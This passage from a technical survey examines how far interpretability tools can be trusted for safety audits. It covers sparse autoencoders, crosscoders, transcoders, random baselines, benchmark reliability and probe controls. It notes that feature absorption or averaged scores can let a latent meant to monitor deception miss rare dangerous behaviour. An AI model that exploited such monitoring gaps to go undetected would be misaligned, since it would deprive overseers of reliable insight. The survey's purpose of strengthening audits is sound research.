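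The second objection is that a large effect could be a good sign. If an SAE has found the directions the model uses and only gets the amounts slightly wrong, all of its error lies along directions that matter. If this were the explanation, nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than a random point. But in Gurnee's data the effect varied widely from token to token, and many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points while others did far more.

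Lee and Heimersheim tested the first objection. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Earlier work had used the difference between a random activation and the original one, but moving in that direction partly erases the original activation, and erasing it has a large effect of its own.

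In layer 6, the SAE errors no longer looked unusual compared with these baselines. They changed the output about as much as the realistic errors did, for SAEs with several levels of sparsity. In some other layers, a difference remained that Lee and Heimersheim could not explain.

This answers the claim that SAE errors are abnormally harmful, but it doesn't make them harmless, because the reconstructions still change the output just as much. An auditor can still infer little about the effect on the model's behaviour from a reconstruction's small distance from the original activation. The evidence comes from one small model, and Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that their main measure, the average KL divergence, may oversimplify.

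Delisle and Tan cite a later study, by Engels and colleagues in 2025, which found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of the SAE's error on it. Random errors could not be predicted this way, so the SAE must be leaving out something systematic, and a list of its latents will not include it.

Some studies measure the change in loss instead of KL divergence, which hides some errors. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 and two other words 0.4 and 0.1. After the replacement, the correct word still has 0.5, but the other two probabilities have swapped. The loss on this word is unchanged, while the KL divergence is 0.4 × log 4 − 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.42 nats. The swap may not matter for some purposes, but it could be the mistake that an auditor wants to understand.

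### Training on KL divergence

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to minimise the effect of reconstruction on the model's output, and these SAEs needed far fewer active latents for a similar increase in loss. On GPT-2 Small, an ordinary SAE that raised the loss by 0.145 used 69 active latents per token, while one trained on KL divergence raised it by 0.144 with 28.

A reconstruction can produce the right output by a route that the model does not use. In the worked example, suppose the activation has a third part, c, which is always 0 on real text, and the log odds are 2b + 2c. A reconstruction could set b to 0 and store b's original value in c. The output would be the same on every input, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the explanation would wrongly say that the model computes its answer from c.

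The large errors in later layers, mentioned earlier, were a sign of this, and Braun and colleagues largely removed them by adding a third term to the training score:

KL divergence + φ‖z‖₁ + β × (average over later layers of ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²)

Here hₖ is the original activation at layer k, ĥₖ is the activation there after the replacement, and β sets the weight of the comparison. With this term, the SAE needed 37 active latents, still about half as many as the ordinary SAE. The two new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

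The extra term would detect the swap in the example if the next layer kept b and c apart, but not if that layer added them together, because its activations would then be the same in both cases. The term is also a squared error, so when one direction, such as PC1, carries nearly all the variance, the term could be small even if the later layers matched poorly on the other directions.

Braun and colleagues consider the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the model's performance, so it makes sense to train for this directly. That is a fair defence of the training method, but after such training, a low KL divergence on similar text is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is right, so an auditor needs another check.

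Two checks on SAEs trained on KL divergence alone gave disappointing results. Braun and colleagues found that the latents were not robust to a change of random seed. Lee and Heimersheim tested whether the latents influence the output more strongly, as one would expect if training had selected them for that. They added each latent's direction to activations where the latent was inactive and measured the change in the output. The latents from KL training had less effect than those of an ordinary SAE with a similar number of active latents. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that KL training spreads the latents more evenly over all directions, including some that hardly affect the model's output. They caution that the comparison may be unfair, since an SAE trained on KL divergence explains more of the model's performance with the same number of latents.

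They also gradually lengthened each SAE's error vector. For SAEs trained on KL divergence, the output changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two typical activations are about 82 apart. So the later layers are insensitive to these errors only up to a certain size, and a low KL divergence at one size doesn't reliably predict the effect of larger errors in the same direction.

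### What an average leaves out

Most of these results are averages over ordinary text, and an average can hide a rare failure. Suppose a model behaves dangerously at one token in 100,000, and the reconstruction removes that behaviour completely, with a KL divergence of 5 nats at that token. The average rises by 0.00005 nats. For comparison, inserting the SAEs of Delisle and Tan into Qwen raised the average loss by 0.065 to 0.115 nats, over a thousand times as much. The failure would be impossible to see, although it concerns the one behaviour that a safety audit most needs to explain. (Average scores for circuits have the same weakness, as noted earlier.)

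The effect is visible even for behaviour that isn't rare. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a base model, which only continues text, with the chat model trained from it. They put the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how much the chat model's predictions changed. The average divergence over the first nine tokens they measured in each reply was more than three times the average over the whole reply. The opening of a reply largely sets its direction, including whether the model refuses a request, so the whole-reply average understates the change where it matters most.

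An auditor can report the divergence separately for chosen kinds of text, or look at the worst cases as well as the average. Both methods need text on which the behaviour occurs, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour may not have.

### Crosscoders and latents that seem to belong to one model

Minder and colleagues studied crosscoders, a type of sparse dictionary for comparing two models. A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of active latents. Each latent has one direction for rebuilding the base model's activation and another for rebuilding the chat model's. If a latent's base direction has shrunk to zero length, the further training that produced the chat model appears to have introduced the latent's concept. Identifying such concepts would help an auditor, since many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers may arise during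 this training.

The original crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error of both models plus a penalty on each latent:

activation × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a concept look specific to the chat model when both models have it.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". It occurs when the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does. In a simplified case, a latent is always active at strength 1 and the base model's activation contains the concept with length m. If the crosscoder gives the base direction length s, the loss is (m − s)² + μs, where μ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at s = m − μ/2, or at zero if m is less than μ/2. With μ = 1, a concept of length 1.6 in the chat model gets a direction of length 1.1, and the same concept at length 0.4 in the base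 model gets a direction of length 0. The concept then looks unique to the chat model, although the base model has it at a quarter of the strength. The missing part ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling, the other artefact, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared latent into two that are active at the same times, one with only a chat direction and the other with only a base direction. The split doesn't change the reconstructions, or the penalty, which adds up the same two lengths. By the proposition in the previous section, this score cannot be used to determine whether the concept is shared.

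To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. It takes the chat direction d of a suspicious latent, with activation f(x) on input x, and finds the multiple β of f(x) · d that best fits the base model's activations h(x):

β = Σ f(x) (d · h(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the base model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.4/1.1 for the base model and 1.6/1.1 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.25, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

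To distinguish the two causes, they repeat the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error and on its reconstruction. If the concept appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it and the cause is decoupling. They accept a latent as specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the ranking of the methods compared below was the same at every threshold they tried.

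On the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. It also produced 109 pairs of latents with nearly the same direction, one apparently specific to the chat model and the other to the base model. Decoupling does not explain all of these pairs, since many were active mainly on different texts. In those cases, the two models may represent the same concept but use it in different situations.

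The remedy was to enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of inputs, so that an average of k latents are active per input. BatchTopK puts no penalty on the length of the directions, so training no longer pushes them to shrink. It also breaks the tie behind decoupling, because two separate latents count twice as much toward the limit on active latents as one shared latent. Most of the latents that seemed specific to the chat model in this crosscoder passed the test, including one that responds to requests for harmful instructions and one that responds when the user says something false.

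Minder and colleagues supported this with a causal experiment. They added sets of chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model reduced the KL divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked most specific did no better than the other half. When they used latent scaling to choose the latents instead, the original crosscoder did almost as well as BatchTopK.

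The difference would not have been visible from the output alone. When Minder and colleagues added all the latents, both crosscoders reduced the KL divergence by about the same amount, 59% over whole replies and 78% over the first nine tokens. They contained similar information about the chat model, but one put much of it in the wrong category.

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, more latents seemed specific to the chat model, but the number that passed the test did not increase. More importantly, over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. An auditor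 who finds no worrying latent among those specific to the chat model has therefore searched only part of the difference. The main experiments also covered only the middle layer of one pair of small models, although the pattern was similar in two Llama models and in some models with more specialised training.

Delisle and Tan provide some independent support. They trained crosscoders on two layers of Pythia-1.4B. With the original penalty at its weakest setting, 7% of latents appeared to belong only to the first layer and 21% only to the second. With TopK, or with a penalty on the combined length of the two directions, none appeared to belong to only one layer.

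BatchTopK fixed the problem that a penalty on activation size caused in crosscoders, but it does not always make latents reproducible. Delisle and Tan found that in ordinary SAEs the penalty made the most important latents reproducible, while BatchTopK left them unstable in models where PC1 dominates. In their own TopK crosscoders, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, and removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to between 83% and 93%. A researcher who switches to BatchTopK to avoid false differences between two models may still need to deal with PC1 before relying on any single latent.

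## Dictionaries tested on known features and against random baselines

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so the studies in the previous section could compare SAEs only with activations, outputs or one another. With synthetic data, researchers know the true features because they choose them, as a set of directions. They build each artificial activation by picking a few features at random, giving each a strength, and adding them up. They train the SAE only on these sums, then measure the cosine similarity between its latents and the true features to see how many it has recovered.

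Such data satisfy the main assumption behind SAEs, that an activation is the sum of a few directions that each stand for one concept. If an SAE fails on them, a violation of that assumption can't be the cause.

### Too few active latents

An SAE's developer has to choose how many latents should be active on an average input, a number usually called L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 produces wrong latents. Papers often compare SAEs by plotting variance explained against L0, as if any low value were equally valid.

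Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main test used 50 features at right angles to one another, with 11 present on average. Some features tended to occur together and others apart. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. They then built an SAE by hand from the true features, also with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, higher than the 2.73 of the trained SAE with the wrong features.

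A simplified case shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose features A and B are each present in 40% of inputs, always with strength 1, and the limit on active latents allows B's latent to be active but never A's. An SAE can add a constant vector to every reconstruction. If B's latent represents only B, adding 0.4 of A to every reconstruction minimizes the error. The average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

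Now suppose A is present in 70% of the inputs that contain B, and in 20% of the rest. The best guess for A is 0.7 when B is present and 0.2 when it isn't. The SAE can make both guesses if the constant includes 0.2A and the direction of B's latent changes from B to B + 0.5A. The error falls to 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.18, but B's latent now represents part of A as well as B.

| How often A occurs with B | How often A occurs without B | Amount of A in B's latent | Error with the true features | Error with the best mixture |
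|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | +0.5 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 60% | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same pattern in a smaller test with five features, the first of which was correlated with each of the other four. They started the SAE from the true features and set L0 to 1.8, slightly below the correct value of 2. Training added some of the first feature to the latents for the other four when the correlation was positive, and subtracted some when it was negative. It did not mix the other four with one another. This test is cleaner than the comparison of errors above, where the hand-built SAE's larger error may be partly due to its lack of a constant vector.

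Negative mixing may be especially common in language, since most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component for Harry Potter.

In the test with 50 features, trained SAEs with an L0 of 1 or 2 explained more than twice as much variance as the hand-built SAE, even though the hand-built SAE had a perfect dictionary. A researcher relying on the usual plot would therefore have rejected the hand-built SAE.

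The correct L0 for a language model is unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. Most concepts are absent from any given input, so an activation should have almost no overlap with most latents' directions. If the latents are mixtures of concepts, more of them will overlap with the activation. The researchers rank these overlaps and take the value at a rank far below the active latents, for example halfway down the list. In the test with 50 features, this value was lowest at the correct L0, which was 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used a few latents were also most accurate near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

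The check takes a lot of compute, because the researcher has to train a series of SAEs, and it does not always reveal an L0 that is too high. There may also be no single correct L0. Some latents for Gemma-2-2B seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

### Feature absorption

An SAE can also learn misleading latents when one feature always comes with another. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of a direction s, for "starts with S", and a direction t, for the word itself. If the SAE has correct latents, with directions s and t, both must be active to rebuild the activation. But if the second latent has direction s + t, it can rebuild the activation alone while the first stays inactive. The error is zero either way, but the second solution gets a better training score because it needs fewer active latents.

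Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this feature absorption, because the latent for the specific word has absorbed part of the general feature. The other latent is still active on most words that start with S, so someone who looks at examples that activate it will label it "starts with S" without seeing the exceptions. An auditor monitoring a latent for deception could likewise miss any kind of deception that has its own latent. The auditor could train a probe for the same property and look for inputs where the probe and the latent give different results, but this requires knowing which property to test.

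### Transcoders that find another way to the same output

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use transcoders to trace how a model arrives at its output, so it matters that the transcoder works the way the model does. In an informal note, Olah (2025) illustrated how this can fail with a toy model that computes absolute values, trained on data with some repeated inputs.

In a simplified version, a network receives three numbers and returns their absolute values. In most inputs, one number is 1 or −1 and the other two are 0, but the input (1, 1, 1) is also very common. A transcoder that works like the network needs three active latents for (1, 1, 1), one for each number. A second transcoder has an extra latent that is active only when the three numbers add up to more than 2 and outputs (1, 1, 1) on its own. With suitable weights, the other latents are inactive on this input and work as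 they do in the first transcoder on all other inputs.

Both transcoders give the right output for every input in the data. The second uses fewer active latents, so it does better on a training score that rewards sparsity, even though it has memorised one answer that the network computes.

Olah suggests that Jacobian matching might help. A network's Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the network returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the memorising latent raises all three outputs to 1.1. Training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian as well as its outputs would penalise this difference.

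Jacobian matching still compares only inputs and outputs, so it may miss other errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied transcoders whose latents can contribute to several later layers. In a toy model of Boolean logic, these transcoders replaced chains of steps with sums of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B, but a transcoder computes C directly from A. The two can have the same outputs and the same Jacobian, even though the transcoder leaves out B.

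### How many features the SAEs recovered

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder problem, with 3,200 true features in only 100 dimensions, so the features overlap. On average, 20 features were present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0, which rules out the error that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described.

They compared four architectures. TopK limits the number of active latents per input, and BatchTopK limits it per batch. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold for becoming active. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation both from its full list of latents and from only the first part of the list, which favors putting general concepts first.

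When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

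In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred about 3 times in a million inputs and the most common about 6 times in a hundred. Although all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. The top 9% by frequency accounted for about 60% of all occurrences, so an SAE could explain much of the variance without recovering the rest.

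An SAE can explain more than 71% of the variance without recovering the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested data with more structure, where a BatchTopK SAE explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between true features and their best matches was still only 0.49.

### Frozen baselines

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing answer key with a comparison. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds each latent's direction. They trained SAEs in which one of these parts had to stay random:

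- In the frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

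If an SAE can score high only by finding the model's features, these baselines should score much lower than ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used three tests besides reconstruction. To test interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent from examples, then had another copy of the model use the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. For probing, they picked the one or five latents that best separated texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

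The third test was causal editing on the RAVEL benchmark. The researcher copies some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the target attribute and for preserving the others.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

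| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some baseline latents had descriptions as specific as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". KL divergence was no better at distinguishing the baselines from trained SAEs, because the soft-frozen SAEs changed the model's output about as little as fully trained SAEs of an older type.

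No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on everything, so Korznikov and colleagues' summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline figure for probing, 0.69, comes from the frozen decoder, while their headline figure for causal editing, 0.73, comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

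Some of the ties in causal editing also provide little evidence about SAEs. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail on every target attribute and preserve all the others. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, all close to what no edit would score, so the test could hardly have distinguished them there.

### What the baselines refute

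The baselines may be less random than they sound. A soft-frozen latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its squared length free to be learned, so it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it may work without exact alignment.

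They also tried stricter limits. When a latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Under this limit, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So the latents' freedom to move explains at most part of the result.

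A second reply is that random directions can carry real information, because activations contain a great deal of information about the text and any direction picks up some of it. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, any of which could happen to track the property being probed. This reply is probably right, and Korznikov and colleagues agree that the size of a dictionary alone can inflate the score. But it means that an SAE can do well on probing without finding the model's features, so a high score doesn't show that it has found them.

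The frozen decoder is also a weaker control than it seems for interpretability and probing, because both tests depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder can still learn. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this by shuffling the directions of a trained SAE among its latents. Although every latent then had the wrong direction, the interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the score for probing with five latents stayed at 0.86. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

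Chanin also tested an SAE whose weights were all random, with the thresholds set so that the usual number of latents were active. It scored 0.69 on interpretability, 0.74 on probing and 0.29 on causal editing, well below the trained SAE on all three. The tests can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from an entirely random one, but they work much less well when one half of the SAE is trained and the other half is random or nearly so.

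Some researchers might object that latents need not be meaningful individually, as long as groups of them capture something together. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and edit latents one at a time, and that in probing with five latents, the best baseline came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE. This only partly answers the objection, because five latents are a small group, and in most of their comparisons the gap was larger with five latents than with one.

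The baselines show that a good score doesn't prove an SAE has found the correct features. Trained SAEs may still have found them, since an SAE with the correct features could get the same scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new architecture and reporting the gap on each test separately.

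Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still found latents that were easy to describe, often with interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. A latent that is active on one word therefore gets a clear and accurate description, but an auditor can't use it to find out what the model learned. To support a claim about learned concepts, a latent would have to do better than latents from a randomised copy of the same model.

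### An audit of the checks

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin audited six of its measures. Two are versions of probing, one with 5 datasets and a newer one, called sae-probes, with 113. Two others are the interpretability score and RAVEL. The remaining two work by removing latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
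- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession, and measures whether this harms that probe more than the probes for other professions.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the test. For probing with one latent, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 on the older version before a single run of each is informative, but by only 0.004 on sae-probes. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above differ by about 0.03 on the older version. TPP was far noisier, with a standard deviation equal to 39% of its average score at the standard setting of ten removed latents.

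Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs and ran the tests at many points during training. A useful measure should rise as an SAE learns. When TPP removed 50 or more latents, its score fell as training went on for all four SAEs. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of ten latents.

A harder test, closer to the choices developers usually face, compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE architecture, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two from sae-probes and one from RAVEL. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The reconstruction measures were the most consistent, but the synthetic tests had shown them to be poor indicators of whether the features are correct.

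Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and how well the SAEs recovered the true features. A correlation of 1 means the measure ranks the SAEs in the correct order. The interpretability score and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them this way.

| Measure | Variation between runs | Change during training | Correlation with feature recovery |
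|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.2% to 1.2% | Rises | +0.48 to +0.87 |
| Interpretability | 0.5% | Rises | Not testable |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.2% | Rises | Not testable |
| SCR | 3% to 7% | Often falls | +0.65 to −0.64 |
| TPP | 3% to 39% | Rises with few latents removed, falls with many | −0.03 to +0.60 |

The correlation for SCR was +0.65 at the standard setting but turned negative when the test removed many latents. Chanin also built an SAE directly from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six measures.

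Probing with 16 latents was too easy a test to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also cannot detect wrong directions in the decoder, as the shuffled SAE showed. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all detected the shuffling, but SCR and TPP are the measures that failed. That leaves RAVEL for anyone who wants to edit a model with an SAE's latents, and nobody can yet compare RAVEL with known features.

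### How closely synthetic data resemble language models

The synthetic data in the audit came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark designed to be more realistic than earlier ones. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A few features are common and most are rare, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

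Several patterns from language models reappear in these data. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but have the best latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well. No SAE detects features as reliably as ordinary probes do: the best reached an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, and the probes averaged 0.97. (A later section covers how SAEs compare with probes on practical tasks.)

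The benchmark also exposed an error that would be hard to find in a language model. Matching pursuit SAEs choose active latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. They explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. The more flexible encoder was apparently exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

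Despite these similarities, the data may be unrealistic in other ways. All features in the benchmark are single directions, but Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as circles. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the designers had to guess, and such guesses can affect the results. When Chanin changed how often features occurred and how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR and feature recovery ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

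The ranking of architectures is also unsettled. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark with different training settings and a different measure of recovery, and found that Matryoshka SAEs did worst and TopK SAEs did best. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions came about as close to the fully trained SAE as those of the other architectures.

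## Random controls for probes and attribution maps

The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are a random control, in which a researcher applies a tool where there is nothing to find and checks whether it gives the same result. Suppose a tool reports a concept in 90% of the models that have learned it, and also in 90% of networks with random weights. A positive report is then no evidence that a model has learned the concept. If the tool reports the concept in only 10% of random networks, a positive report multiplies the odds that the model has learned it by nine. Both calculations assume that a model without the concept behaves like a random network, which may not be true.

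In a famous random control from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, SAEs, attribution maps and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

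### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined this problem with ELMo, an early language model. One task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Many words nearly always have the same label, so a probe that can identify a word could memorise its label.

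Their control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. If "walk" happens to draw "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The labels must stay fixed for each word, because if every occurrence drew its own label, no probe could predict the labels of new examples and every probe would pass. Hewitt and Liang then define

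selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They also tested probes that predict each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. In the control task for these probes, a given word's assigned parent is always itself, always the first word in the sentence or always the last.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
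| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the linear probe and the larger non-linear probe are almost equally accurate, but the non-linear one learns random labels nearly as well as real ones. It could therefore have memorised the real labels, though this doesn't prove that it did, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not help, but cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

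Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer makes it harder for the probe to identify individual words, so the probe has to rely more on grammatical information.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison by that measure, although the paper's other results pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should succeed whatever representation it receives. If success also depends on the representation, then so does selectivity, which makes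 it harder to use as a measure of the probe alone.

Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues include them in their survey as a baseline for probes in safety research, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to part-of-speech labels in African languages. Others have adapted the method to test for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions tend to succeed, but not what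 separates success from failure within a position.

The score in that study was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels within each word would not have tested for this shortcut, so researchers have to think of a shortcut before they can design a control for it. High selectivity also does not show that a probe will work on new kinds of text, which is a problem for the deception probes discussed later.

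### Amnesic probing

Control tasks test whether a probe found information in the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the model uses that information by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performed. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for a property and deletes the directions that the probe relies on. It repeats this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

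Deleting directions may harm a model whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, in an experiment where BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
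|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

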